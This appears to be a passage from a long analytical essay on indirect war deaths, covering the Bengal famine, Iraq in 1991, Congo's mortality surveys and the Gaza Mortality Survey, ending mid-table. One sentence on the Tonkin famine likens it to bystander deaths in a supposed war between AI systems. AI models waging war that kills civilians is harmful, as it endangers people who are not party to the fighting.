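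The economist Utsa Patnaik makes a different case for intent, arguing that Britain deliberately used inflation to reduce what poor Indians consumed and free more goods for the war. *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, a reply to Roy on the anthropologist Jason Hickel's website, calls this view "widely understood", which overstates the agreement among historians. If Patnaik is right, the hunger served a war aim, as it did in the blockade of Germany, and the victims were not bystanders in the strict sense. But a government can want people to consume less without wanting them to die. On the present evidence, most of the deaths were unintended, though by the autumn of 1943 ministers could foresee many of them.

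### Counting the dead

Researchers estimate the famine's death toll by comparing the deaths that local officials registered during it with those registered in earlier years. In the demographer Arup Maharatna's figures, the registered death rate averaged 19.5 per 1,000 people a year between 1937 and 1941, then rose to 31.8 in 1943 and 28.8 in 1944. The excess over the two years totals 21.6 per 1,000, or about 1.3 million deaths, based on Bengal's 1941 census population of 60.3 million.

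The true number must be higher, because rural officials missed many deaths even in normal years. Researchers therefore estimate what share of deaths officials recorded and adjust the total upwards. The scholarly consensus of about 2.1 million implies that officials recorded roughly six in ten of the excess deaths. Small differences in the assumed share, or in the period covered, explain much of the disagreement between estimates.

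| Estimate | Deaths (millions) | Share of Bengal's population |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest published estimate | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| Famine Inquiry Commission | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Scholarly consensus | 2.1 | 3.5% |
| Sen | 2.7–3.0 | 4.5–5.0% |
| Paul Greenough, historian | 3.5–3.8 | 5.8–6.3% |

Sen's total is high partly because he counted deaths until 1946, reasoning that death rates took years to return to normal. Historians still use figures above the consensus, such as the 3.5 million given in *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (Siegel, 2018).

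Most of the victims died of disease. Malaria accounted for 43 per cent of registered excess deaths in 1943 and 71 per cent in 1944. The next largest named cause was cholera in 1943 and smallpox in 1944. Officials seldom recorded starvation as a cause of death, so the registered figures understate it. *The Bengal Famine*, an account on Bowbrick's website, attributes perhaps 1.5 million deaths to hunger and the same number to the epidemics that followed. More than two-fifths of the registered excess deaths came in 1944, after the price of rice had fallen. Hunger had weakened people, families had left home in search of food, and the authorities reserved the newest malaria drugs almost entirely for soldiers and priority workers.

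The cyclone and the fungus would have struck Bengal in peacetime too, so some of the famine's victims might have died anyway. Ó Gráda thinks the harvest shortfall would have been manageable without the war, in which case few of them would have died. Bengal would still have had Burma's rice, the boats and the usual trade between provinces to make up the difference.

### A ratio in the thousands

The ratio of indirect to direct deaths is nearly useless for Bengal. Suppose that Japanese air raids killed 500 people there. With 2.1 million indirect deaths, the ratio would be 4,200. If the raids killed 1,000 people, it would fall to 2,100, although the famine was just as deadly. Which fighting is counted matters even more. Adding the perhaps 200,000 soldiers who died in the Burma campaign to the direct deaths would reduce the ratio to about 10.

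Anyone who applied the four-to-one rule to 500 bombing deaths would have expected 2,000 people to die in the famine. The share of the population that died, about 3.5 per cent, is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how many people the bombs killed.

### Other famines behind the lines

The loss of Burma's rice also killed people on the far side of India. Travancore, a princely state near the country's southern tip, grew tea, rubber and other crops for sale and bought much of its rice from abroad. About 90,000 people died there between 1942 and 1944.

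In the Chinese province of Henan, drought ruined the harvests of 1942 and locusts followed. The front between Chinese and Japanese forces ran through the province, and the Chinese government kept collecting taxes in grain to feed its troops. By common estimates, the famine killed 2 to 3 million of the province's roughly 30 million people. When the Chinese army retreated through Henan in 1944, villagers attacked its soldiers, as German peasants had done in the Thirty Years' War.

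Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, suffered a famine in the winter of 1944–45. Japanese forces and the French colonial administration had both taken rice at low fixed prices, and typhoons had damaged the autumn crop. The south had rice to spare, but American aircraft were bombing the railway and the coastal ships that normally carried it north. Estimates of the death toll range from 400,000 to 2 million. The Americans wanted to cut Japanese supply lines and had nothing to gain from starving Vietnamese villagers, so this famine is another close parallel to bystander deaths in a war between AI systems.

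Java had no major land fighting between the Dutch surrender in March 1942 and Japan's defeat. The Japanese occupiers forced farmers to hand over rice and conscripted labourers. They also restricted trade between districts, which kept food from places that needed it, as local trade barriers did in India. Drought cut the harvest in 1944. One widely used estimate is 2.4 million deaths, about 5 per cent of the island's people.

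In Greece, countries at war with each other agreed to let food through. Germany, Italy and Bulgaria had occupied the country in 1941 and taken much of its food, while the British blockade cut off the imported wheat its cities depended on. Tens of thousands of people died in and around Athens during the first winter. Britain at first held the occupiers responsible for feeding the Greeks, but in early 1942 it agreed to let relief ships pass. Germany and Italy promised the ships safe passage and agreed to leave the food for civilians. Neutral Sweden provided ships, Canada gave 15,000 tons of wheat a month, and Swedish and Swiss officials oversaw the distribution. Regular deliveries began in the late summer of 1942. Death rates had already fallen from their winter peak, so the ships did not end the first famine, but Athens had no other famine on that scale during two more years of occupation.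 The wheat came to about 25 kilograms a year for each of Greece's roughly 7 million people. Bengal would have needed 1.5 million tons a year to match that amount per person, and the Allies would have had to divert most of the ships from the war effort.

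## Iraq in 1991: the loss of electricity and clean water

Electricity was the first necessity that Iraqi civilians lost in 1991. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations Security Council had responded with sanctions that stopped most of Iraq's trade. In January 1991 a US-led coalition began a six-week war, fought mostly from the air, that drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In March and April Saddam Hussein's government fought uprisings in the Shiite south and the Kurdish north.

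Before the war, Iraqis had safe water, unlike people in most of the countries in the Geneva Declaration table. Better sanitation and health care had reduced infectious disease during the 1980s, and the country had built about 18 large hospitals, according to an intelligence assessment that the US Department of Defense (1995) later released.

### From power stations to polluted water

Ten investigators from Harvard, most of them doctors, lawyers and law students, toured Iraq in late April and early May 1991. Cormick reported in the Australian newspaper Green Left that they found the country generating about 20 per cent of its pre-war electricity. Iraq's whole water system ran on electricity. Both of Baghdad's sewage plants stopped within the first week of the war because they had no power, according to notes on the Harvard report published by CASI, a group that campaigned against the sanctions.

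A power failure pollutes drinking water in several ways. Pumps stop, so pressure in the mains falls and taps run dry. Without full pressure to keep it out, sewage from neighbouring pipes leaks into the mains through breaks. Treatment plants release raw sewage into rivers, and people without tap water drink the river water. Chlorine would kill most of the bacteria, but the war had also destroyed Iraq's capacity to make it, according to a second assessment from the US Department of Defense (1995).

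The International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) describes what 87 researchers found in late August and early September. Only one of the 18 water treatment plants they inspected was working at full capacity. In five of the seven provinces where they checked, more than 60 per cent of people no longer had tap water at home. Of 158 samples of household drinking water, 106 contained coliform bacteria, a sign of contamination by faeces. Some of this contamination may have begun before the war.

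Typhoid, cholera and gastroenteritis had become epidemic, and hospitals had little or no fluid to rehydrate patients. In some hospitals, sewage had backed up into the wards. The American intelligence analysts, who had no reason to exaggerate the harm, also blamed worse health mainly on the breakdown of public services.

### Child deaths in the 1991 survey

The International Study Team also interviewed mothers in about 9,000 households, without Iraqi officials present. Ascherio, Chase and colleagues published the full analysis in the New England Journal of Medicine as *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992). The mothers had given birth to 16,076 children since January 1985, and 768 of these children had died. Between January and August 1991, the age-adjusted death rate for children under five was 3.2 times the earlier rate (margin of error 2.8 to 3.7). The researchers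 estimated that 46,900 more children died than would have at the earlier rate.

The usual measure is the under-five mortality rate, the number of children per 1,000 births who die before age five. In this survey it rose from about 43 to 128. The team's preliminary report had given a lower pre-war rate of 27.8 and a wartime rate of 104.4. It gave the increase as 380 per cent, but the correct figure is about 276 per cent.

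Death rates quadrupled among babies aged 1 to 11 months but less than doubled among newborns. Dirty water would produce this pattern, since many newborns drink only breast milk, and newborn deaths are often due to complications of birth. Hunger could produce it too. The interviewers recorded when children had died but not why, so the survey can't show how many died of diarrhoea.

The regional figures are harder to explain by the bombing of power stations. Mortality rose 5.3-fold in the north and 3.4-fold in the south, but only 1.7-fold in Baghdad, which had lost both its sewage plants. The government fought the uprisings in the north and south, and huge numbers of people there fled their homes. Baghdad also got cleaner water sooner than Basra and other southern cities, so slow repairs may explain part of the difference. In the north, mass flight seems at least as likely a cause.

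### Daponte's five categories

Beth Osborne Daponte first estimated Iraq's losses as a demographer at the US Census Bureau. She put the number of civilians killed directly at 13,000 and later civilian deaths at about 70,000, according to the press article *Toting the Casualties of War*. The bureau moved to fire her in 1992, as the Roanoke Times reported in *Gulf War Death Toll Claims a Job* (1992). With funding from Greenpeace, she then published a revised count for 1991 in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (Daponte, 1993).

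| Category | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Soldiers killed in the war | 56,000 |
| Civilians killed in the war | 3,500 |
| Civilians killed in the uprisings | 30,000 |
| Soldiers killed in the uprisings | 5,000 |
| Deaths from disease and other health effects | 111,000 |
| Total | 205,500 |

She took the number of soldiers killed from the military analyst William Arkin, who put it between 49,000 and 63,000. For civilians killed in the war, she compared a list of incidents from eyewitness and human rights reports with the Iraqi government's count. She used the higher number in each governorate, because either source could have missed deaths. This gave a total of 3,664, which she lowered to 3,500 to allow for over-reporting. She was least certain of the figures for the uprisings.

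To estimate deaths from disease, Daponte projected Iraq's 1987 census forward to a population of 18.4 million in 1991. She estimated that without the war, 37 of every 1,000 babies would have died before their first birthday, and about 110,000 people of all ages would have died that year. The International Study Team's data gave a post-war infant death rate of 93 per 1,000. Daponte looked up this rate in model life tables, which are standard schedules of death rates at every age. She applied the resulting rates to everyone who had survived the violence and subtracted the deaths expected without the war, which left 111,000 excess deaths.

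Daponte's method has a large weakness because it infers the deaths of people aged 15 or over, about 41,000 of the 111,000, from the deaths of babies. She acknowledged that model life tables might not describe a population after a war. She also applied one death rate to the whole year, assuming that it was too low for the first half and too high for the second. Her figure for children, about 70,000, almost exactly matches the journal's 46,900 extended to twelve months at the same rate. The agreement doesn't confirm either number, because both come from the same survey.

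### How the denominator changes the ratio

*The Many Victims of War* based its ratio of 3.3 for this war on Daponte's work. Its total of 144,500 deaths equals her 111,000 deaths from disease plus the 3,500 and 30,000 violent deaths that the paper counts as civilian, so the ratio appears to leave out all 61,000 dead soldiers. But Daponte assumed that three-quarters of those 30,000 people were fighting, some as army deserters.

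The table divides the same 111,000 deaths by different counts of direct deaths.

| Direct deaths counted | Number | Indirect deaths per direct death |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in the war | 3,500 | 32 |
| The same, plus unarmed civilians killed in the uprisings | 11,000 | 10 |
| All civilians, including armed rebels (the Geneva Declaration's choice) | 33,500 | 3.3 |
| Soldiers and civilians killed in the war, without the uprisings | 59,500 | 1.9 |
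| Everyone killed by violence | 94,500 | 1.2 |

These ratios are all correct, but comparing the 32 with another war's ratio that includes soldiers would lead to a false conclusion.

The number of soldiers killed is also disputed. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 100,000, give or take 50,000. Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, estimated between 20,000 and 26,000. In an article reported by The Independent, the analyst John Heidenrich calculated a maximum of 6,500, partly because American troops had buried only 577 bodies. The ratio for everyone killed by violence falls to 0.8 if 100,000 soldiers died and rises to 2.5 if 6,500 did.

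*A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* (Li, Flaxman and colleagues, 2016) provides a partial check, based on a 2011 survey that asked 4,287 Iraqi adults about the fates of their brothers and sisters. From the answers, the researchers estimated that war injuries killed about 11,000 people aged 15 to 60 in the six months of the Gulf War and 25,000 in the eight months after the coalition withdrew. The uprisings seem to explain the later deaths better than the researchers' presumption that many of the victims had died of earlier wounds. Respondents blamed coalition forces for 19 of the 63 violent deaths they reported for 1990 and 1991, and Iraqi soldiers, police or militias for 34.

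The two estimates add up to 36,000, well under half of Daponte's 94,500 violent deaths. The survey has wide margins of error and omits children and old people. Dividing Daponte's 111,000 by 36,000 gives a ratio of about 3 with soldiers included. This is close to the Geneva Declaration's figure, but only by coincidence.

### Bombing and sanctions

Before sanctions, Iraq imported roughly 70 per cent of its food. In the year after they began, food prices rose by 1,500 to 2,000 per cent, and government rations covered at most half of what people needed. Some children would probably have died even without the bombing of power stations.

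The bombing and the sanctions also made each other's effects worse. Bombs damaged the power stations, and the sanctions made it hard to buy parts from the foreign companies that had built the stations. The International Study Team's engineers thought the water plants suffered more from a lack of spare parts and chlorine than from war damage, but Iraq needed to import chlorine because the war had destroyed its own production. If a child died because a bombed pump stayed broken, removing either the bomb or the sanctions might have saved that child, so the death cannot be correctly divided between them.

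Daponte (2007), in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, accepted that it can be impossible to separate the effects of war and sanctions in Iraq. She suggested that demographers estimate death rates for each period and leave political scientists to argue about blame. Her estimate of 111,000 deaths therefore includes some from sanctions, although the Geneva Declaration attributes all of them to the war in its ratio.

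### The claim of half a million child deaths

During the 1990s many people came to believe that the sanctions, which lasted until 2003, had killed about half a million children. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces the history of this number. In 1995 researchers working for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization returned to Baghdad households from the 1991 survey, using interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government. They reported that under-five mortality had risen from 33 to about 245 per 1,000, and estimated that the sanctions had killed 567,000 children. This estimate was later corrected, but few people noticed. One of the researchers, Sarah Zaidi, went back with international supervisors in 1996 and 1997, and many mothers did not confirm the deaths reported in 1995. Some of the reported deaths had been miscarriages or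 stillbirths.

Unicef's much larger survey of 1999 seemed to settle the question. The government again provided the interviewers, who covered 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq. The survey put under-five mortality there at 131 deaths per 1,000 live births for 1994 to 1999, compared with 56 a decade earlier. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Opponents of the sanctions cited the survey, and so did Tony Blair, who told Britain's Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that the invasion had brought the rate down from 130 to 40.

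After the 2003 invasion, researchers collected full birth histories in three more national surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three put under-five mortality for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000 live births, and none showed a huge rise after 1990. The United Nations quietly revised its own estimates in 2009. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted.

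Mothers forget or leave out some deaths when interviewers ask about them years later, so the newer surveys may undercount them. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and interviewed every household again, but the rates were still low. People also tend to omit old deaths more than recent ones, which would lower the figures for the 1980s more than those for the 1990s and exaggerate any rise rather than hide it.

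Dyson and Cetorelli call the deception "beyond doubt", which is a little too strong, because they don't know whether officials changed the data during the interviews or afterwards, and their case rests on the disagreement between surveys. The campaign group GICJ rejects their conclusion in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. But three surveys contradict the one behind the half-million figure, which is no longer credible. The sanctions may still have killed many children. A working group for an independent inquiry estimated that there were no more than 68,000 excess deaths among children under five between 1991 and 1996, a figure cited in *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*.

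### What is left of the 1991 estimates

The Iraqi government did not run the 1991 survey, so the evidence of fraud in 1999 doesn't discredit it. But the later surveys cast doubt on its results, because they show only a slight rise in child mortality between 1990 and 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli think the International Study Team probably underestimated child mortality before the war and overestimated it for 1991. The team had warned that many dates of death were missing and that mothers might have left out deaths from before 1990.

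A short rise in deaths might not show up in annual figures, but one as large as the team reported would. If under-five mortality had been 128 per 1,000 until August and then immediately fallen back to 43, the average for 1991 would still have been about 100. If the rate had instead risen by 10 per 1,000, not 85, the journal's estimate of 46,900 excess child deaths would shrink to about 5,500.

Daponte's main result was that disease had killed far more people than weapons had. She wrote in 1993 that changes large enough to overturn it would be difficult to justify, but the later surveys may justify them. If disease killed about 28,000 people, a quarter of her estimate, the Geneva Declaration's ratio would fall from 3.3 to 0.8, and the ratio of disease deaths to all violent deaths would fall from 1.2 to 0.3.

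The evidence of a large rise in child mortality is better for the Kurdish north, where Unicef supervised the 1999 survey itself. The survey found that under-five mortality rose from 72 per 1,000 in 1987 to 128 in 1991, then fell to 68 by 1993. Since the increase began in the 1980s, well before the Gulf War, the loss of electricity can't explain it, and Dyson and Cetorelli attribute it mainly to Saddam Hussein's persecution of the Kurds.

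The engineers' inspections are good evidence that bombing power stations can stop pumps and pollute drinking water across a country within weeks. Nobody has established how many people died as a result. Fast repairs may have kept the number down. Using salvaged parts, Iraqi engineers raised electricity output from about a fifth of its pre-war level in early May to 68 per cent of the 1990 peak by early September. The International Study Team feared that without imports the water system would fall to 5 or 10 per cent of capacity within months. Under-five mortality was about 40 per 1,000 later in the decade, which makes a lasting collapse on that scale unlikely.

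## Two modern wars with opposite ratios: Congo and Gaza

The estimates for Iraq in 1991 rest largely on one household survey, which later surveys called into question. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an aid organisation carried out five surveys during and after the war of 1998–2002, and researchers still disagree about whether the war killed a few hundred thousand people or more than five million. Gaza has had fewer surveys, but the best of them gives a much firmer ratio of violent to indirect deaths. Nearly all the estimated excess deaths in Congo were indirect, whereas in Gaza about nine in ten were violent during the first fifteen months of the war that began in October 2023.

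### Five surveys in Congo

The war began in August 1998, when rebels attacked the capital, Kinshasa. Rwanda and Uganda sent troops, and by 2001 a front line divided the country into a rebel-held east and a government-held west. The warring parties signed a peace deal in December 2002, but smaller conflicts continued in the five eastern provinces.

In February 2000 the New York Times reported that the war in Congo had killed 100,000 people, which the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo* calls a clear underestimate. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, surveyed the five eastern provinces in 2000 and 2001 and the whole country in 2002, 2004 and 2007. Fighting kept its teams out of many places. In 2002 Roberts, Ngoy and colleagues (2003) could sample areas holding 31.2 million people in the west but only 9.3 million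 in the east.

The fifth survey, reported in Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues' *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, had the widest coverage. It sampled 35 health zones, the districts through which Congo runs its health service. The researchers picked 31 at random and the other four because earlier teams had visited them repeatedly. In each zone they selected 20 villages or streets and visited 20 households in each one, for a total of 14,000 households. Local nurses asked who lived in each household and who had been born or had died there since January 2006.

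The nurses recorded 2,899 deaths over 16 months in households with 85,465 living members. After weighting, this gave a national death rate of 2.2 per 1,000 people a month. Only 14 of the deaths were violent. More than half of the deaths were from malaria and other fevers, diarrhoea, chest infections, tuberculosis and conditions of newborn babies. Nearly half of the dead were under five.

Coghlan and colleagues then subtracted a baseline of 1.4 deaths per 1,000 a month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Congo had not held a census for more than twenty years, so they used the middle of ten published population figures, 59.9 million. This gave 727,000 excess deaths, with a plausible range of 522,000 to 1.05 million. Adding the results for earlier periods brought the total to 5.4 million.

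| Period | Area | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 to 2002 | Five eastern provinces | 3.3 million |
| January 2003 to April 2004 | Whole country | 600,000 |
| May 2004 to December 2005 | Whole country, not surveyed | 735,000 |
| January 2006 to April 2007 | Whole country | 727,000 |

Nobody surveyed the third period, so Coghlan and colleagues estimated its death rate by averaging the rates measured before and after it. Fewer than 10 per cent of the deaths were violent. In the east, the violent share fell from about 11 per cent early in the war to 0.6 per cent in the last survey.

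### The choice of baseline

In its 2010 study *The Shrinking Costs of War*, the Human Security Report Project, a research group at Simon Fraser University in Canada, disputed the total. It argued that the baseline death rate was too low. Congo ranks at or near the bottom of Africa on almost every measure of development, so more people would have died there in peacetime than in an average African country. According to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), a summary of the debate, the Project recalculated the last three surveys with a higher baseline, and the toll fell from more than 2.8 million to less than 900,000.

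The higher baseline was 2.0 deaths per 1,000 people a month, the rate in western Congo in 2000. Its effect is easy to reproduce for the last survey, using the national death rate of 2.2, the 16 months it covered and a population of 59.9 million.

| Baseline (deaths per 1,000 a month) | Where it comes from | Excess deaths, January 2006 to April 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Unicef's figure for Congo before the war | 960,000 |
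| 1.4 | Average for sub-Saharan Africa, used by the IRC | 770,000 |
| 2.0 | Western Congo in 2000, used by the critics | 190,000 |

Moving from 1.4 to 2.0 removes three-quarters of the deaths. (The IRC's own 727,000 is slightly below the 770,000 here because its researchers calculated each region separately.)

The Project also considered what would happen if Congo's death rate averaged 2.0 over the next ten years, a little lower than before. The IRC's method would yield another 5.8 million excess deaths, while a baseline of 2.0 would yield none.

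The surveyors replied that their choice was conservative. Unicef had put Congo's prewar death rate at 1.2, and at least two sources gave 1.25 for 1998, so using either figure would have raised the toll. But Coghlan and colleagues admitted to doubts about those figures, and 1.2 is hard to believe because it would mean that, after decades of economic decline, Congolese people were less likely to die than the average African. The surveyors also noted that Congo spent less per person on health than any other country.

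Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) agrees with the IRC because researchers measured the critics' baseline of 2.0 in 2000, when the war had already been going on for two years. The west was fairly peaceful that year, but it suffered extreme inflation and unrest, and hundreds of thousands of people had left the countryside for its cities, so the baseline probably includes some deaths that the war caused. The true figure may well lie between 1.4 and 2.0, but nobody measured it.

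Comparing violent areas with peaceful ones avoids the need for a peacetime death rate. In the 2004 survey, death rates from all causes were clearly higher in insecure zones, and a statistical analysis suggested that without the violence they would have been almost normal. This is good evidence that the conflict was still causing deaths from disease then.

By 2007, zones where someone had died violently no longer had higher death rates than the others. Lubero, in the troubled province of North Kivu, had a rate of 0.8, while Vanga, in the west, had 3.0. Death rates had also risen in a central region largely free of fighting since 2002, where Coghlan and colleagues pointed to poor harvests, insect infestations and floods. They still included these deaths in the conflict's toll, because they counted every death above the African average.

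### The early samples

A higher baseline only slightly reduces the estimate of excess deaths in the first years of the war. In the eastern provinces, the death rate for 1999 to 2001 was 5.4 per 1,000 a month. Subtracting the IRC's earlier baseline of 1.5 leaves an excess of 3.9, and subtracting 2.0 leaves 3.4, which is 13 per cent less. The accuracy of the estimate for those years depends almost entirely on whether the surveyors visited typical places.

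The Human Security Report Project argued that they had not. It compared the IRC's death rates for children with those from a Demographic and Health Survey, one of a series of standardised national surveys, and found that the survey's rates were much lower and slowly falling. The Project concluded that the two sets of rates could not both be correct and that the IRC's first two samples were unrepresentative.

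This criticism affects roughly 2.6 million of the 5.4 million deaths, those not derived from the last three surveys. If the early results stood and only the later baseline changed, the total would still be about 3.5 million. The Project argued for a larger reduction. The Taipei Times (2010) quotes the Project's report as finding the usual estimates "at least twice as high as they should be", while African Arguments' *Are Wars Becoming Less Lethal?* (2010) describes the claimed exaggeration as threefold. Such a large reduction requires rejecting much of the early evidence as well as changing the later baseline.

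The epidemiologist Les Roberts, who had led the early surveys, called the criticism "erroneous speculation" in an open letter quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *New study argues war deaths are often overestimated*. He wrote that his teams had worked carefully but crudely, as they had said at the time, and at great risk to their lives. By calling the work crude, he concedes part of the criticism, although a crude sample can undercount deaths as easily as overcount them.

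Coghlan and colleagues gave reasons to expect an undercount. In 2004 the surveyors left out 5.4 million of the east's 22.9 million people because of insecurity. In the fifth survey, interviewers found nobody to question in more than a fifth of households and replaced them with neighbouring households. A limited check in 2002 had found death rates 43 per cent higher in households that were empty on the first visit. These omissions could well have lowered the results of the later surveys, but they don't explain why the early surveys found so many more child deaths than the national one.

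HuffPost's *Data Bombshell Crushes Congolese Death Reports* defended the surveys partly because medical journals had published them after peer review. Reviewers can check the calculations, but they can't supply the peacetime death rate, because nobody recorded it.

The slow fall in child mortality doesn't resolve the question either, because the peacetime baseline may have been falling too. A contributor to African Arguments ran into this problem in Ethiopia, where child mortality fell every year until 2001 and stopped falling during the drought of 2002. The drought killed many additional children if the baseline is the expected fall, but none if it is the previous year's rate.

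This limits what the Project's broader evidence can show about Congo. Mack (2010), in *Ensuring Health Statistics in Conflict are Evidence-Based*, reported that child mortality rose in only 5 per cent of the years countries spent at war between 1970 and 2008. Roberts had objected that the Project should have studied the people affected by conflict, and Mack replied that it had set out to measure national rates. Those rates are at least relevant to a claim of 5.4 million deaths across the country.

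### Estimates from population records

Demographers have also tried to estimate the toll without asking families about recent deaths. In *Overmortality in Congo (DRC) during the 1998-2004 Conflicts*, Lambert and Lohlé-Tart (2008) complained that public figures and officials repeated the IRC's figure of four million deaths without checking it. The European Commission had earlier asked the two demographers to help check Congo's 2005–06 voter registration. They combined the number of registered voters with the 1984 census, a 1950s population survey and United Nations estimates of life expectancy, and concluded that the conflict had killed about 183,000 people.

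Their method avoids the problem of finding representative villages but has other problems. They had to project the population forward from a census held fourteen years before the war, so a small error in the assumed growth rate could outweigh 183,000 deaths in a country of about 60 million. Voter lists also include only adults, while small children made up nearly half of the deaths in the IRC's last survey. The result casts doubt on the highest estimates but is too uncertain to replace them.

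In *The D R Congo conflict (1998-2004)*, Kapend, Hinde and Bijak used the 1984 census and three later household surveys to project the population with and without the war. They estimated a loss of 2.4 million people assuming no migration, and 1.7 million after allowing for it. Their period ends in 2004, so the proper comparison is with the IRC's 3.9 million for 1998 to 2004, not with 5.4 million. They too found that the choice of baseline determined the size of the loss. Their later paper, *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998–2004* (2020), recommended giving a range of plausible estimates instead of a single best figure.

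The ratio of indirect to direct deaths also depends on the total. *The Many Victims of War* put violent deaths in Congo at an average of 51,000 a year from 1998, or about 440,000 by April 2007. With 5.4 million excess deaths, the ratio is 11. It falls to 5 if the true total was half as large, and to 3 if it was a third. These ratios include fighters who lived in ordinary households but probably exclude many soldiers in barracks. They also keep the number of violent deaths fixed, although it came from the same disputed surveys. Lambert and Lohlé-Tart's estimate of 183,000 is smaller than this number of violent deaths alone, so the two can't both be right.

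### The Gaza Mortality Survey

Israel began its military campaign in Gaza after Hamas-led fighters attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Gaza's Ministry of Health, part of the Hamas-run administration, regularly published the number of violent deaths, but studies based on its records didn't cover excess deaths from hunger and disease. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) estimated both kinds of death from a survey of 2,000 households, the first survey of the war to use a representative sample of Gaza's population.

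Palestinian interviewers did the fieldwork between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They couldn't enter the north, Gaza City or Rafah, so they looked for people from those areas among displaced families farther south. They visited tent camps, schools used as shelters and the remaining houses, and chose ten households at each of 200 sites. Of the 2,058 households they approached, 58 refused.

The interviewers first listed everyone who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023, then asked what had happened to each person. This made it harder for families to add dead relatives from other households, who might then be counted twice. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently and 64 had died in other ways, including accidents.

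Spagat and colleagues weighted the answers to match the pre-war population and estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95 per cent interval of 63,600 to 86,800 that allows for chance in the choice of households. They also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths. US Census Bureau population projections implied that 7,716 people would have died in the same period without the war. Subtracting those expected deaths leaves 8,540 excess non-violent deaths, with an interval of 4,540 to 12,500.

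The estimates of 8,540 indirect deaths and 75,200 direct deaths give a ratio of about 0.11 indirect deaths for each direct death. Combining the most extreme ends of the two intervals gives ratios from 0.05 to 0.20. The ratio includes fighters. Hofmann (2025), in *Gaza*, reports that interviewers avoided asking whether anyone belonged to Hamas because people could have suspected them of being Israeli agents.

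The peacetime baseline affects the ratio far less in Gaza than in Congo. Even with a baseline of zero, which would make all 16,300 non-violent deaths in Gaza excess deaths, the ratio would be only 0.22.

Other evidence supports the survey's estimate of violent deaths. The Ministry of Health had recorded 49,090 by the same date, about 35 per cent fewer. An earlier study had compared overlapping lists of the dead to estimate how many people were missing from all of them, and estimated that the ministry's count to June 2024 was 39 per cent too low. That study relied partly on the ministry's own data, but its method was quite different from a household survey. The combined share of women, children and older people among the violent deaths was also similar, at 54 per cent in the ministry's records and 56 per cent in the survey.

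One survey team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues found that it had worked in several heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. The high count might also suggest careless or dishonest interviewing, but leaving out all of the team's interviews lowers the estimate of violent deaths to 64,100, and with the other figure unchanged, the ratio would still be only 0.13.

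### The projection of four to one

In July 2024 a letter in the medical journal The Lancet projected that there could be four indirect deaths in Gaza for every direct one, the same ratio that *The Many Victims of War* had proposed as a global average. Applied to the survey's 75,200 violent deaths, that ratio would give about 300,000 indirect deaths, which is one in seven of Gaza's people and 35 times the survey's estimate. The survey also contradicts a group of doctors who had worked in Gaza and claimed in October 2024 that 62,413 people had already died of starvation and its complications.

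The projection was wrong as a description of what had happened by January 2025. If it is read as covering deaths long after the fighting, a count that stops after fifteen months can't fully refute it. But even with no further violent deaths, nearly 67,000 more people would have to die indirectly for the ratio of indirect to violent deaths to reach 1.

Spagat told Hofmann that Gaza's population was young and fairly healthy when the war began, with high vaccination rates, and that aid had kept many people alive. Some groups still suffered terribly. About 40 per cent of kidney dialysis patients died or left Gaza. But there were probably only 1,000 to 2,000 such patients, so even if all of that 40 per cent died, that would be at most 800 deaths. Reports of patients dying for lack of treatment are so far compatible with a low ratio.

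As in Gaza, most excess deaths in the recent wars in Kosovo and Yemen were violent. Spagat and colleagues cite a record of the dead from the Kosovo war that lists only 281 of 13,517 deaths as indirect, and a study of Yemen's war between 2015 and 2019 that attributed about two-thirds of excess deaths to combat.

### What the Gaza survey could have missed

Between 449,000 and 494,000 people, about a fifth of the pre-war population, were still living in areas the interviewers couldn't enter. Displaced families from the same areas represented them in the survey, but those who stayed had less access to aid and may have died at higher rates. Spagat and colleagues calculated that higher mortality there could raise their estimates by 7 to 27 per cent. The survey also missed households in which nobody survived.

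An estimated 12,200 people were missing. Spagat and colleagues treated them all as alive, though some may have been under rubble or in detention. If they had all died violently, the ratio would fall slightly, to 0.10. If they had all died of hunger or disease, which is very unlikely, it would rise to about 0.28.

The survey's date matters more. A ceasefire began ten days after the interviews and collapsed in March 2025. Israel imposed a total blockade on aid after the survey, and in August 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, an international system for assessing hunger, declared a famine in Gaza City. The survey includes none of the resulting deaths. Spagat had warned in July that many survivors were malnourished and that an outbreak of infectious disease could change things quickly. In the published paper, he and his colleagues wrote that the ratio had probably risen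 since January.

The figure of 0.11 therefore covers the first fifteen months of the war. In Darfur, the ratio rose steeply after the worst of the killing had ended, and the same could happen in Gaza.

### Why the ratios are so far apart

The ratio of 11 for Congo is nearly a hundred times Gaza's 0.11, but the death rates behind the ratios do not clearly show that hunger and disease were far deadlier in Congo. The table compares Gaza with Congo at the time of the last IRC survey, under both baselines. Both sets of figures include fighters who belonged to the surveyed households.

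| | Violent deaths per 1,000 people a year | Indirect deaths per 1,000 people a year | Indirect deaths per direct death |
|---|---|---|---|
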